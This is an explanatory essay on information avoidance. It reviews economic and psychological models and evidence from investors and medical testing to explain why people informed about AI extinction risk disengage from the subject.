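# Information avoidance and how informed people disengage from AI risk

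## What it means to avoid information about a danger

Information avoidance is choosing not to obtain or attend to information that one knows is available and free. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in medicine and personal finance, where people skip test results and stop checking their investments when the market falls. Artificial intelligence (AI) presents a similar puzzle. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that about three in four Americans are at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet few of them act on this concern. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) counts around three hundred people at a London protest in February 2026 that its organisers described as the largest AI safety protest yet held.

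Informed people may disengage from AI risk because they look away from it. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, which is frightening enough that people might not want to think about it. But "looking away" can mean several things, some of which have nothing to do with fear.

### What counts as avoidance

The strictest definition comes from economics. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) call avoidance active only if the person knows the information exists and either has free access to it or would turn it down even if access were free.

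The condition that access be free matters most, because it rules out other reasons for not learning something. A patient who skips an expensive medical test may be saving money, dreading the result, or both, and may blame the price when dread was the real motive. If the test is free and a bad result would not raise her insurance premium, it is much harder to explain skipping it by anything other than dread. The condition also excludes a lot of ordinary ignorance about AI. A long technical report on the risks of a new model takes an evening to read, and people may skip it to save time. Economists call this rational inattention, and Golman and colleagues leave it out of their definition because attention is limited. So most people who have never read an argument about AI risk are not avoiding information in the strict sense. A man who crosses the kitchen to switch off a two-minute radio item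 on the subject because it upsets him probably is, since switching it off took more effort than listening.

People can know that information exists and avoid it without knowing what it contains, but they also avoid information they already know. Someone with an empty bank account may not log in to look at the balance, and an author whose paper was rejected may not read the reviewers' comments. This kind of avoidance is the important one for a study of informed people, because someone who has already heard that AI could be catastrophic can only avoid returning to that information.

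### Four ways of doing it

Golman and colleagues count as avoidance any behaviour or mental process that spares a person the conclusions an unbiased reading would lead to, which includes much more than not looking at the information.

The simplest way to avoid information is not to look at it. A lecturer who suspects that the term went badly never opens the teaching ratings. An engineer who builds products on an AI model knows that its developer has published a safety evaluation, but never opens it for fear of the results.

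Not attending starts after a person has received the information. For example, a man reads a leaflet about the disease that killed his father, then puts it in a drawer and deliberately thinks about something else. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to produce today's AI, gives a first-hand example in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls evaluating a preprint of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the danger of losing control of superhuman machines. He followed the arguments intellectually but had not digested what they meant for his career, and he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

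Biased interpretation is subtler, because the person does look at the information and think about it. A couple who have fallen in love with a house may read the surveyor's warning about damp as boilerplate. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read the papers of a legal case and predicted the judge's ruling, with pay for accuracy. Some learned which side they would represent before reading, and others afterwards. Those who learned before made much more biased predictions and more often failed to reach a settlement, at a cost to themselves. An AI researcher might do the same with safety findings, picking apart the method of every alarming result and accepting the comforting ones without scrutiny. Bengio thinks human nature pushes researchers towards "finding comfort in reassuring arguments". He may be right, although people also accept reassuring arguments because the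 arguments are good, and the two cases look alike from the outside.

People can help themselves forget. They can keep reminders of a happy holiday but none of the quarrel that ended it, or avoid going over a bad memory so that it fades. In laboratory experiments that Golman and colleagues review, participants who cheated for money when given the chance later remembered less of a moral code than the others did, even when the experimenters paid for accurate recall. A newspaper reader shaken by an AI researcher's public resignation in September might mention it to nobody and by Christmas have forgotten what the researcher was worried about. Forgetting is the hardest of the four tactics to demonstrate, because people forget most of what they read in newspapers anyway.

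The same review also includes self-handicapping, in which people choose tasks far too easy or too hard for them so that they learn nothing about their own ability from the result. Self-handicapping has no obvious counterpart in AI risk.

### Avoiding, not seeking and putting off

Psychologists tend to define avoidance more loosely. In 2010, Sweeny, Melnyk and Miller proposed what is probably the most common definition, which covers anything a person does to prevent or delay getting information that is available but may be unwelcome. It has no condition about cost, and delay is enough, so a woman who puts off reading about AI until after her exams counts even if she reads everything then. The definition is narrower in one respect, because it concerns acquiring information, and so it fits awkwardly with someone like Bengio, who had read the book.

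In a later review also called *Information Avoidance*, Jeremy Foust and Jennifer Taber separate avoiding information from merely not seeking it, and ask whether the person intends to miss it, for how long, and how much it concerns them personally. In *Information Avoidance in the Modern Age*, a podcast interview from the Association for Psychological Science, Foust gave the example of someone who oversleeps and misses the morning news. On their account this is not avoidance, because avoidance is intentional, and a general lack of interest does not count either. Foust also suspects that it can be better to put information off. People who learn something before they feel ready often respond by playing it down, whereas someone who waits might come back able to act on it. He presents this as a question for research, and few people have tested it.

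Intention is hard to observe, however, and some avoidance consists of doing nothing. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child*, a paper on parents of seriously ill children, includes a passive form, such as not asking the doctor a question that might bring an unwanted answer. An outsider cannot easily tell this from having no questions. Fear is not a reliable sign either. *Embodied Irrationality?* lists cases of avoidance without fear, such as parents who would rather not know the sex of their unborn child and journals that hide authors' names from reviewers to keep reviews fair.

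Hicks, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Information avoidance*, object that researchers outside information science usually assume the avoided information is true and relevant, which makes avoiding it look like denial, and that people often use the label to blame. They would rather treat avoidance as one of the ordinary ways people manage the information that reaches them, often to good effect. Their objection is especially strong for AI, because people who stop reading about AI catastrophe are turning down forecasts and arguments on which experts disagree, whereas patients who refuse a blood test are refusing a fact. Anyone who calls these readers avoiders for that reason alone is assuming that the warnings are sound.

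### Believing that something can be done

Foust lists people's belief in their ability to handle threatening information as one influence on whether they avoid it. Research on frightening messages relies on three related kinds of belief about handling the danger itself.

Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) argues that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without much difficulty if it made this its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of very complex machines. Someone who accepts this argument has high response efficacy for government restrictions, whether or not the argument is correct.

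Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action. The same reader may be convinced that restrictions would work but not know how to get a meeting with a legislator or what to say in one. Or she may think that AI safety research is valuable but that she could never do it. Wiblin, who writes for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that most people cannot move into full-time work on the problem.

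Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the danger. Wiblin appeals mainly to this belief, arguing that each person's effect is modest but the public as a whole could probably have more influence than the AI companies. A reader can agree that mass pressure would work and still doubt that enough other people will take part.

People can believe they are able to take an action without believing it will work. For example, nearly anyone can sign a petition to slow AI development, but few people think that one signature will slow it.

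### Five explanations for disengagement

Disengagement means no longer thinking about, talking about or acting on a danger one has heard of, whatever the reason. For example, a software developer might have read several serious articles about AI risk last year, talked about them for a week and not raised the subject since. Her silence could be explained in at least five ways.

An informed person who stops reading about AI risk may be avoiding the subject because it frightens her or raises questions about her job that she would rather not face. The best sign of avoidance would be that, when offered a free one-page summary of the latest evidence, she gives up money or convenience to escape it, as some people do to escape the result of a medical test. Her choice of articles would also help distinguish avoidance from lost interest, since an avoider would probably skip an alarming article and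 open one that promises good news, whereas someone who has lost interest would skip both.

She may not believe it, in the sense that she finds the danger implausible without having gone far into the arguments for it. A disbeliever reads the summary without discomfort, gives the danger a low probability even when she answers anonymously, and should change her estimate if she learns something that bears on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, suggests that even some professionals disbelieve in this way. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the idea. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already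 worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

A developer may believe the danger is real but care more about other things. Issue salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people think important, and it can be low even for an issue they consider deadly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a US poll in which 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. To detect low priority, researchers have to ask people to rank problems against each other, because people can rate every problem as serious when they rate them one at a time. A developer who ranks AI ninth will read a free summary of the risk, agree with it and go back to worrying about her mortgage. She wouldn't give up anything to avoid the summary, but she wouldn't give up much to act on it either.

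Alternatively, a person may rank the danger near the top of her concerns but see nothing useful to do about it. All three kinds of efficacy may be low, and then silence is a reasonable response. This is easy to mistake for avoidance because she will stop reading. Standard economic theory values information only insofar as it improves a decision, so a person with no decision to make loses nothing by not reading. But she would not pay to stay ignorant. Researchers can test this explanation by offering her a concrete step that she finds credible, without changing the information about the danger. If the explanation is right, she takes the step while her estimate of the danger stays the same. Hopelessness may also turn into dread over time, in which case both explanations are true of her, and a credible step should lead her to start reading again as well as to act.

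The last possibility is that she has worked through the arguments and thinks they fail. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, holds that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. The psychologist Steven Pinker has publicly argued that AI may not be so dangerous. Both still pay attention to the subject, but a reader who quietly shares their view may do nothing about the risk, and a pollster could not tell her from the other four. Unlike them, she can state the argument she rejects in a form its supporters would accept, and can name evidence that would change her mind.

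Opponents seldom apply that test to each other. Pinker describes his own contribution as reasonable argument, but in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls Pinker's public writing on the topic "dishonorable". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, records the claim that researchers and institutions deny the danger because it unsettles them. It also records one speaker's claim that talk of extinction comes from the status anxiety of prominent men who are used to being the smartest people around. Even if people have these motives, that does not settle whether their beliefs are true.

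Several of these explanations can fit one person at once. When Bengio read Russell's book, he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, which is disbelief, at least about the timing. He thought existential concerns deserved attention but would matter only in a distant future, which is low priority. He and his colleagues thought such systems would be so unlike existing ones that it was hard to design safety mechanisms for them, which comes close to having nothing useful to do. And he says that he looked the other way. Some of the evidence favours disbelief. He had read the book, and within months of ChatGPT's release he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years and signed a public letter urging caution, much as a disbeliever would on meeting new evidence. But he also says that accepting the danger was painful, and that on some days he still wishes he could brush the thoughts away,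 which suggests avoidance. He wrote all this after changing his mind, though, and may be judging his earlier self unfairly.

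## Why a person might refuse free and useful information

Standard economic theory holds that free information can never leave a person worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. Suppose she has to choose among several actions without knowing what the world is like. Without information she picks the action with the best average result. With information she can still pick that action, whatever she learns, and she switches only if something else now looks better. Writing u(a, s) for the payoff of action a when the state of the world is s, and x for what she learns:

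E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | x ) ] ≥ max over a of E( u(a, s) )

On the left she chooses after learning x, and on the right she chooses once, in ignorance.

Suppose a person thinks a warning has a 0.2 chance of being sound, and a free report will settle the matter. If the warning is sound, acting on it gains her 30 units of wellbeing. Acting on a false alarm would waste so much effort that she does nothing while she is unsure. The report lets her act only when the warning is sound, so its expected value to her is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, and on the standard account she reads it.

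The proof assumes that nobody else responds to what the person knows. Golman and colleagues mention a union leader who avoids polling the workers about management's first offer, because he bargains better if he doesn't know whether they would accept it. The proof also assumes that the person trusts her later self. A gambler who wants to bet on her team to win two games in a row may avoid watching the first, in case a win tempts her to keep the money. Willful ignorance, which is avoiding knowledge that would oblige one to act against one's own interest, is a similar case. For a frightening subject, the most important assumption is that beliefs affect a person only through what she does about them.

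### Dread

Several economists have dropped that assumption. In models by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) and by Botond Kőszegi (2003), which Golman and colleagues review, a patient feels better or worse today depending on what he expects to happen later. In the simplest version, the woman with the report feels dread D(q), where q is the probability she assigns to the warning being sound.

Reading will not necessarily make her feel worse on average. She starts with a 0.2 probability that the warning is sound. Reading has a one-in-five chance of making her certain that it is sound and a four-in-five chance of making her certain that it is false, so her average belief afterwards is still 0.2. If her dread is proportional to the probability, say D(q) = 50q, it is 10 before reading and averages 10 afterwards. Reading makes her feel worse on average only if dread rises more than proportionally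 with the probability, so that a faint suspicion hardly bothers her and certainty is terrible.

Suppose D(q) = 50q². Her dread without the report is 50 × 0.2² = 2. If she reads it, she has a one in five chance of a dread of 50, which averages 10. Reading therefore adds 8 to her expected dread, more than the 6 she would gain by acting, so she refuses the report even though it is free and would have helped her.

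Now suppose that acting on bad news gains her 50 instead of 30. Reading is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, which exceeds the 8, so she accepts. The switch comes at a gain of 40. The danger and her fear of it are the same as before, but she expects to achieve more by acting, which is where perceived efficacy matters. If a successful action is worth 100 to her, a gain of 30 means she gives it a 30% chance of success, and a gain of 50 means she gives it a 50% chance. Doubt that the action works (response efficacy) and doubt that she could carry it out (self-efficacy) lower the gain in the same way. Golman and colleagues cite results that fit, including one in which far more people wanted a medical test once a treatment existed.

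The squared curve is only an assumption, and some people's dread may have the opposite shape. If dread rises steeply at the first suspicion and more slowly after that, as 50√q does, hers is about 22 before she reads the report and averages 10 afterwards, so reading it is a relief on average. Golman and colleagues think that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. In a study they describe of patients who had bowel operations, those whose operations were irreversible grew happier over six months until they were about as happy as the general population, whereas those whose operations might be reversed started slightly happier and grew steadily less happy.

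A more serious problem is that the model predicts avoidance whether people expect good news or bad. With the squared curve, learning the truth adds 50q(1 − q) of dread, which is 8 whether someone starts at 0.2 or 0.8. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler pointed out that in models of this family, a person who dislikes information when she expects the worst also dislikes it when she expects good news. Real people are more selective, like the investors who check their accounts mainly when the market is up. People also pay to learn things that cannot affect any decision, which a dread model alone cannot explain. So the strict version is wrong as a general account of avoidance. The point about efficacy still holds, because it requires only that reading causes some distress that the benefit of a useful action can outweigh.

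### People who already believe the danger is real

The dread model does little to explain why informed people avoid information. If the woman starts at 0.95, her dread is about 45 without the report and 47.5 on average with it. Reading the report adds little to her dread because she has almost nothing left to learn, yet she may still leave the room when a documentary on the subject comes on.

The documentary has no news for her, but she avoids it because it would make her think more about a belief she already holds. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory on this idea. It uses a utility function that Golman and Loewenstein had proposed earlier, in which a belief affects a person's wellbeing in proportion to how much attention she gives it. Suppose that a belief would lower her wellbeing by 50 units if she thought about nothing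 else. In an ordinary week it takes up a twentieth of her attention and lowers her wellbeing by 2.5. If the documentary raises that share to a half, the loss is 25, even though she thinks the belief is no more likely to be true than before.

The theory splits the desire for a piece of information into three parts that add up:

desire = instrumental value + curiosity + motivated attention

Instrumental value is the gain from making better decisions. Curiosity is the gain from settling a question that is on a person's mind, holding attention fixed, and it is never negative in the model. Motivated attention is the effect of thinking more about whatever the person ends up believing, which is positive for pleasant beliefs and negative for painful ones. The theory therefore avoids Eliaz and Spiegler's objection, because it allows the same person to open good news eagerly and leave bad news unread.

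A person's attention to a question depends on how much the answer matters to her, how strongly her surroundings bring the question to mind, and surprise, meaning how far the news moves her beliefs. In the formal model, news draws attention to a belief through surprise. If she already believes in a danger, an article that repeats what she knows does not surprise her, so it can draw her attention only by reminding her of the danger. That is plausible, since investors log in repeatedly on weekends after the market has risen, when there is nothing new to see, but the experiments did not test it.

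In the experiment on good and bad news, 498 people recruited online took either an easy or a hard test. Each person then learned that their score was one of two possibilities, and could find out which by doing an unpaid extra task. When both possible scores were above average, 60.4% completed the task, compared with 38.7% when both were below average. Those two groups differed in ability as well as in the news they expected, so it is better to compare the groups that the researchers randomly assigned to each test. Of these, 58.5% completed the task after the easy test and 43.7% after the hard one. Equal rates would have counted against the theory and against the claim that people turn away from bad news in particular. But more than a third of the people who could only get bad news still did the task, presumably out of curiosity.

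Another of the five experiments suggests that curiosity fades quickly. People who received a link to their score soon after the test were more likely to start the task within an hour than people who received it later (29.7% compared with 19.1%). Over the whole week, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

These results concern scores on a short test that affected nothing afterwards, which is very different from human extinction. Applied to AI risk, the theory implies that believers will avoid reminders as much as new findings, and will more readily take a useful step, such as a standing donation, if it doesn't require dwelling on the danger. Attention would be the wrong explanation if believers skipped only the articles that might change their minds and willingly reread the rest.

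### What information is good for

Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, arrive at a similar list from psychology and law. Information can change what people do, how they feel and how they understand the world, for better or worse in each case. People estimate these three effects and combine them into a single value, then seek the information if the value is positive and avoid it if it is negative.

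The third question helps explain a case that the standard theory handles badly. A retired teacher who sees nothing she can do about AI has no decision that a report could improve, and the report will probably upset her. She may read it anyway because she wants to understand the century her grandchildren will live in. Someone with the same fears and lack of options who cares less about understanding will put it down. A message that gives people a clearer picture of how the danger might arise could therefore keep some of them reading even if it offers them nothing to do, although the framework doesn't predict how many.

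Sharot and Sunstein also allow that people can get the calculation wrong. People discount the future, so they may give distress tonight more weight than a better decision next year, and they may weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. *Would You Want to Know?*, a short account of the framework, notes that people sometimes seek too much information and sometimes too little.

The framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any choice after the fact. It can attribute a decision to read to the information's value for action or understanding, and a decision not to read to feelings that outweighed both. Researchers can test it by asking people to rate a piece of information for usefulness, feeling and understanding before offering it to them. If all three ratings together predicted who reads no better than the usefulness ratings alone, there would be no reason to keep three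 values.

### Choosing the comfortable belief

In the models so far, a person who receives bad news believes it. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, allow beliefs to be biased. People in their model enjoy expecting a good future, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads to worse decisions later, because they act on what they expect. They hold the beliefs that maximize their average wellbeing over their whole lives, counting both the anticipation and the results of their decisions.

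Such people will nearly always be somewhat too optimistic, because a small underestimate of a danger brings some comfort and does almost no harm. Suppose that underestimating a danger by b brings a comfort of 10b, and that preparing too little as a result does harm of 50b². An underestimate of 0.02 then brings 0.2 of comfort and 0.02 of harm. The best underestimate is 0.1, where the comfort is 1 and the harm is 0.5. At 0.2, the harm equals the comfort. If the same mistakes did ten times as much harm, the best underestimate would be 0.01.

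Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start out with rosy beliefs ("This paper will be easy to write") and think harder about the odds when a mistake would have serious consequences. They do not think that anyone adopts such beliefs deliberately. People in their model are unaware of their bias and update on new evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, but they start out too hopeful. They can believe that a possible disaster has no chance of happening, though they cannot believe that an impossible event might happen.

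When a person cannot affect a danger and nothing she does depends on it, underestimating it does not make her decisions worse, so in the model she can dismiss it completely. Low efficacy would then produce disbelief, and a pollster would record as a sceptic someone who might have taken the danger seriously if she had had a use for the belief. Someone who can take a useful step should therefore give the danger a higher probability than a similar person who cannot. The model would be wrong if people's probabilities were the same whatever they stood to lose by getting them wrong. In its support, Brunnermeier and Parker point to professionals such as weather forecasters, whose probabilities are very accurate. Mayraz (2011) found evidence against it by assigning people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their predictions of that price varied with what they stood to gain from it, even though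 accurate predictions earned them money. The model can explain that result only if the pay for accuracy was too small to outweigh the comfort of expecting a favourable price.

Strictly interpreted, the model explains false optimism better than it explains avoidance. A person who doesn't know that she is biased expects a free report to confirm her hopes, so she has no reason to refuse it. Golman and colleagues explain avoidance by supposing that people also stay away from whatever might force them to lower their hopes, which requires people to suspect, at some level, that their hopes are poorly founded.

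### Denial that spreads

Other people can change how painful the truth is. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) studies a group working on a shared project that may turn out well or badly, such as a bank building up its holdings of risky mortgages. All the members see the same warning sign at the same time, and each can either take it at face value and stop or explain it away and carry on. This isn't ordinary herding, because nobody has private information that others could learn by copying them. But the members' current wellbeing depends partly on what they expect to happen later.

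In a numerical example, the project has a 0.8 chance of being good before any warning. If everyone works on it, each member gains 10 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad. A tenth of that gain or loss depends on the member's own work and the rest on the others' work. Working costs 0.5. Each unit a member expects to gain or lose later adds or subtracts 0.12 today.

A warning sign now shows that the project is bad. A member who explains it away keeps working, which costs her 0.5 in effort and 1 for her own tenth of the damage, 1.5 in all. What she gets in return depends on the others:

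- If they face facts, they stop, and the damage never happens. Accepting the truth means expecting 0. Denying it means expecting the full 10, since in a group that never deceives itself she has no reason to distrust her own optimism. The comfort is worth 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, less than the 1.5 it costs, so she faces facts too.
- If they are in denial, they carry on. Accepting the truth now means expecting to lose 9 through their work, however sensibly she behaves. Denying it means expecting 6, because in a group that explains away every warning an absence of bad news proves nothing, and she falls back on the original 0.8. The difference of 15 is worth 1.8 in comfort, more than the 1.5, so she joins them.

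The same group with the same evidence can therefore settle into shared realism or shared denial, and either state sustains itself. Bénabou calls the mechanism "Mutually Assured Delusion". It arises when other people's denial makes things worse for a person, which makes the bad news harder for her to accept. When their optimism helps her, as in a sports team that keeps trying when it is behind, the news is less bad and easier to accept, so denial by some members makes denial by others less likely. Bénabou derives a similar result for people who avoid the information altogether. If one member's ignorance leads him to take risks that fall on the others, they too would rather find out later.

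The model predicts most denial where people cannot easily leave and their fortunes depend heavily on what others do. Bénabou's examples include employees whose pensions are in company shares and problems that no individual can affect, such as global warming. For the public, AI risk resembles the second kind, and staff at AI companies may also be in the first position. In a hierarchy, beliefs spread from managers to staff, because a manager's delusions harm the staff more than theirs harm the manager. Worse news can reduce or increase denial. It makes a member's own mistakes more damaging, which can shock a group out of denial, but it also increases the harm she suffers from everyone else's mistakes. When members' fates are closely linked, the second effect can outweigh the first, and a more alarming warning can push a realistic group into denial.

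That last prediction matters for anyone writing warnings, but the evidence for it is thin. When Bénabou wrote, he knew of no formal study of such motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The most telling evidence he cites is that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. They would hardly have bought if they had known that prices would crash and had been cheating their customers. But they may have been wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with comfort.

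An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving groups identical evidence and varying only whether one member's mistaken persistence helps or harms the rest. If Bénabou is right, denial should spread in groups where it harms the other members and die down in groups where it helps them. If it spread equally in both, people would be copying each other or making the same honest mistake. The same would be true if denial were at least as common among members who could easily leave the project as among those who couldn't.

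## Studies of people who choose not to know

Anyone with an online investment account can check its value at any time in about a minute. The company that runs the account records every login, so economists can see when people look and when they stay away. They don't have to ask people, who may not admit to avoiding something or even notice that they do it.

### Investors who stop looking

Investors can learn roughly how the market has done from the news, but they have to log in to see what happened to their own savings. If they log in only to decide whether to buy or sell, they have about as much reason to check after the market falls as after it rises. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) tested whether investors check less after a fall. They call this tendency the ostrich effect, a name Galai and Sade had coined for a related habit of ignoring financial risks.

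Their model includes a reason to look at bad news as well as a reason not to. Suppose the market falls and the headlines alone lower an investor's wellbeing by 10 units. Looking at her account makes the loss more vivid, so her wellbeing falls by 15 instead, but she then gets used to the loss and next month's statement doesn't hurt. If she doesn't look, she gets used to only part of the loss, and the statement lowers her wellbeing by another 2. The total is 12 if she doesn't look and 15 if she does, so she stays away. After a market rise of the same size, these reductions become increases, and she logs in to enjoy the gain. But if, after a fall, she would adjust so slowly without looking that the statement would lower her wellbeing by 6, the total for not looking is 16, and she does better to look straight away. The model therefore allows both the ostrich effect and its opposite, and only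 data can show which is more common.

Between 2002 and 2004, people looked up their Swedish state pension accounts 120 to 140 more times a day when a stock index was 1% higher relative to its recent average, an increase of a little over 1%. The evidence for this was fairly weak in one of the two versions of the analysis. The effect was larger among American customers of the investment company Vanguard, who logged in 18,000 to 23,000 more times a day with the same change, compared with a daily average of about 417,000 logins.

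Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 100,000 individual Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008 in *Financial Attention* (2015). They chose account holders who received no paper statements, so that logging in was the main way to see a balance. Logins were 9.5% lower on the day after the market fell. Few account holders were logging in to trade, since half traded on at most one day in the two years.

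A fall in the market still reduced logins by about 8% after Sicherman and colleagues controlled for press coverage and expected market volatility. Each extra front-page story about the stock market raised logins by about 4%. People who held only bonds logged in more when shares were down, perhaps because they had escaped the losses and found it pleasant to look.

Investors logged in less after a small fall, but after a daily fall of more than about 3% they logged in more than after a day with no change. During the crash of late 2008, many checked their accounts when they must have known that the news was bad. Sicherman and colleagues also mention a much smaller study, by other researchers, with mixed results. The gap in logins between good and bad days could come from people savouring gains as well as from people avoiding losses. If avoiding losses fully explained the gap, investors should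 log in more in flat markets than in falling ones, but Karlsson and colleagues found only mixed support for that. The login records are therefore clear evidence that people prefer to look at good news, but weaker evidence that they avoid bad news.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test available since 1993 can show for certain whether she has.

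In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey used records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined a long-running study. Over ten years, about 7% of them took the test, and only about 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease.

The laboratory charged $200 to $300 for the test, and counselling could double the bill. Insurance would have covered it, but many people who took the test paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private. These sums were small compared with how useful the result could be. People who were sure they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure they didn't, and the two groups also differed in their finances, pregnancies, divorces and leisure. People who didn't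 know behaved almost exactly like those who were sure they were healthy. This was largely true even of people whose symptoms put their risk above 90%.

Many of them were also too hopeful. Among untested people whose symptoms made the examining doctor at least 99% confident that they had the disease, the average estimate of their own chance of carrying the gene was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance. The original paper miscalculated the true risks and so overstated how common this optimism was. The corrected figures show that people with few symptoms judged their risk about right and only those with advanced symptoms were too optimistic.

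Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model of comfortable beliefs, altered so that it can account for avoidance. A person at risk decides about the test first, knowing the true odds, and settles into a belief afterwards. If she takes the test, she can no longer choose to believe that she is healthy. Over most of the range of risk, the value of the test to her is:

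p × (harm − comfort) − cost

Here p is her chance of carrying the gene, harm is what she loses if she is a carrier but has planned her life as though she weren't, and comfort is what a carrier gains from believing that she is healthy. Suppose the harm is 60, the comfort 50 and the cost of the test 6. At a risk of 0.5 the test is worth 0.5 × (60 − 50) − 6 = −1, and she declines it. At 0.8 it is worth 0.8 × (60 − 50) − 6 = 2, and she takes it. This fits the data, since people tended to take the test when new symptoms appeared. If the comfort is greater than the harm, she never takes the test. The standard account of information has difficulty explaining these choices, because it gives no reason for a person to believe that she is healthier than she is.

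Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, object that the disease itself may produce some of the optimism. It damages parts of the brain that people use to notice their own impairments. Patients rate other people's abilities accurately but overrate their own. In one study of known carriers, half of those who developed visible symptoms were at first unaware of them. Klinowski and Paulsen also point out that the people with the most visible symptoms were the most likely to say they had no risk, whereas the model predicts that people will abandon this belief once their risk is high enough.

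Their objection is a good one, and the most striking cases of denial in these data may not be motivated at all. The objection explains less about why people refuse the test. About half of the children of affected parents don't carry the gene and have no damage of this kind. Since only 7% of the whole group took the test, most of these healthy people must have declined it too.

The lack of a cure is probably part of the reason. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer took a genetic test, as did about 40% of those with a family history of colon cancer. Doctors can act on those results. But the cancer tests are also less conclusive, since they only raise or lower a person's estimated risk, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a treatment.

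### How common avoidance is in medicine

Huntington's is a rare disease with an unusually definite test. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. Overall, 30.3% of people avoided medical information or said they were likely to.

The rate of avoidance was 24% for diabetes, 29% for cancer, 32% for HIV, 40% for Huntington's and 41% for Alzheimer's. It was highest for the two diseases that doctors can do least about, as expected if people weigh distress against the chance to act. The ranking is uncertain, though. The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies and has a 95% interval of 2% to 81%, and the intervals for diabetes (13% to 36%) and Huntington's (26% to 55%) overlap. The Huntington's figure does not include the people Oster and colleagues studied,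 whose rate of refusal was far higher than 40%. One reason may be that many more people say they would take a genetic test than actually take one, as Oster and colleagues note.

The definition of avoidance is broad enough to include refusing a test, putting off the doctor, not returning for a result and merely saying that one would rather not know. Some of this has little to do with dread. Golman and colleagues describe a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, in which 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Only 23% of these people, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they had stayed away out of fear. The others presumably had reasons such as distance, work or forgetting, although some may not have wanted to admit they were afraid.

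Offer and colleagues also examined 19 characteristics and found that 16 were statistically significantly correlated with avoidance. The table gives the psychological ones. A positive correlation means that people with more of the characteristic avoided information more.

| Characteristic | Correlation with avoidance | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stigma | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.49 | 3 |
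| Self-efficacy | −0.28 | −0.36 to −0.21 | 12 |
| Information overload | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.32 | 12 |
| Trust in the medical system | −0.25 | −0.36 to −0.14 | 13 |
| Fatalism | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.26 | 12 |
| Capacity to process information | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.12 | 10 |
| Anxiety | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 19 |
| Perceived threat | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.07 | 19 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one thing does not help predict the other. If 30% of people avoid information, and people are divided into two equal groups by their confidence about managing their health (self-efficacy), a correlation of −0.28 would mean that about 43% of the less confident group and 17% of the more confident group avoid it. For anxiety, a correlation of 0.14 would mean about 36% of the more anxious group and 24% of the less anxious group. These differences are large enough to matter to a clinic,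 but they are a poor guide to what any particular person will do. Self-efficacy accounts for only about 8% of the variation in avoidance between people.

Stigma has the largest correlation with avoidance but the least evidence, with three estimates from fewer than 1,800 people. Four unpublished studies with no effect would be enough to make the correlation statistically insignificant, compared with 107 for self-efficacy. Demographic characteristics mattered much less. Employed, educated, married and richer people avoided information slightly less, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.15, and gender and race made no difference on average.

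The zero for perceived threat is surprising if avoidance is a response to fear, but it is an average of very different results, from −0.42 in one study to 0.28 in another. The models in the last section suggest why. A person who thinks a disease is serious has more to gain from an early diagnosis but also more to dread, and which effect is stronger depends on what she thinks she could do about a bad result. The two effects could cancel out across many diseases and populations. People could also differ in ways nobody has measured. Offer and colleagues did not test whether the effect of threat depends on self-efficacy, so the average does not show which explanation is right.

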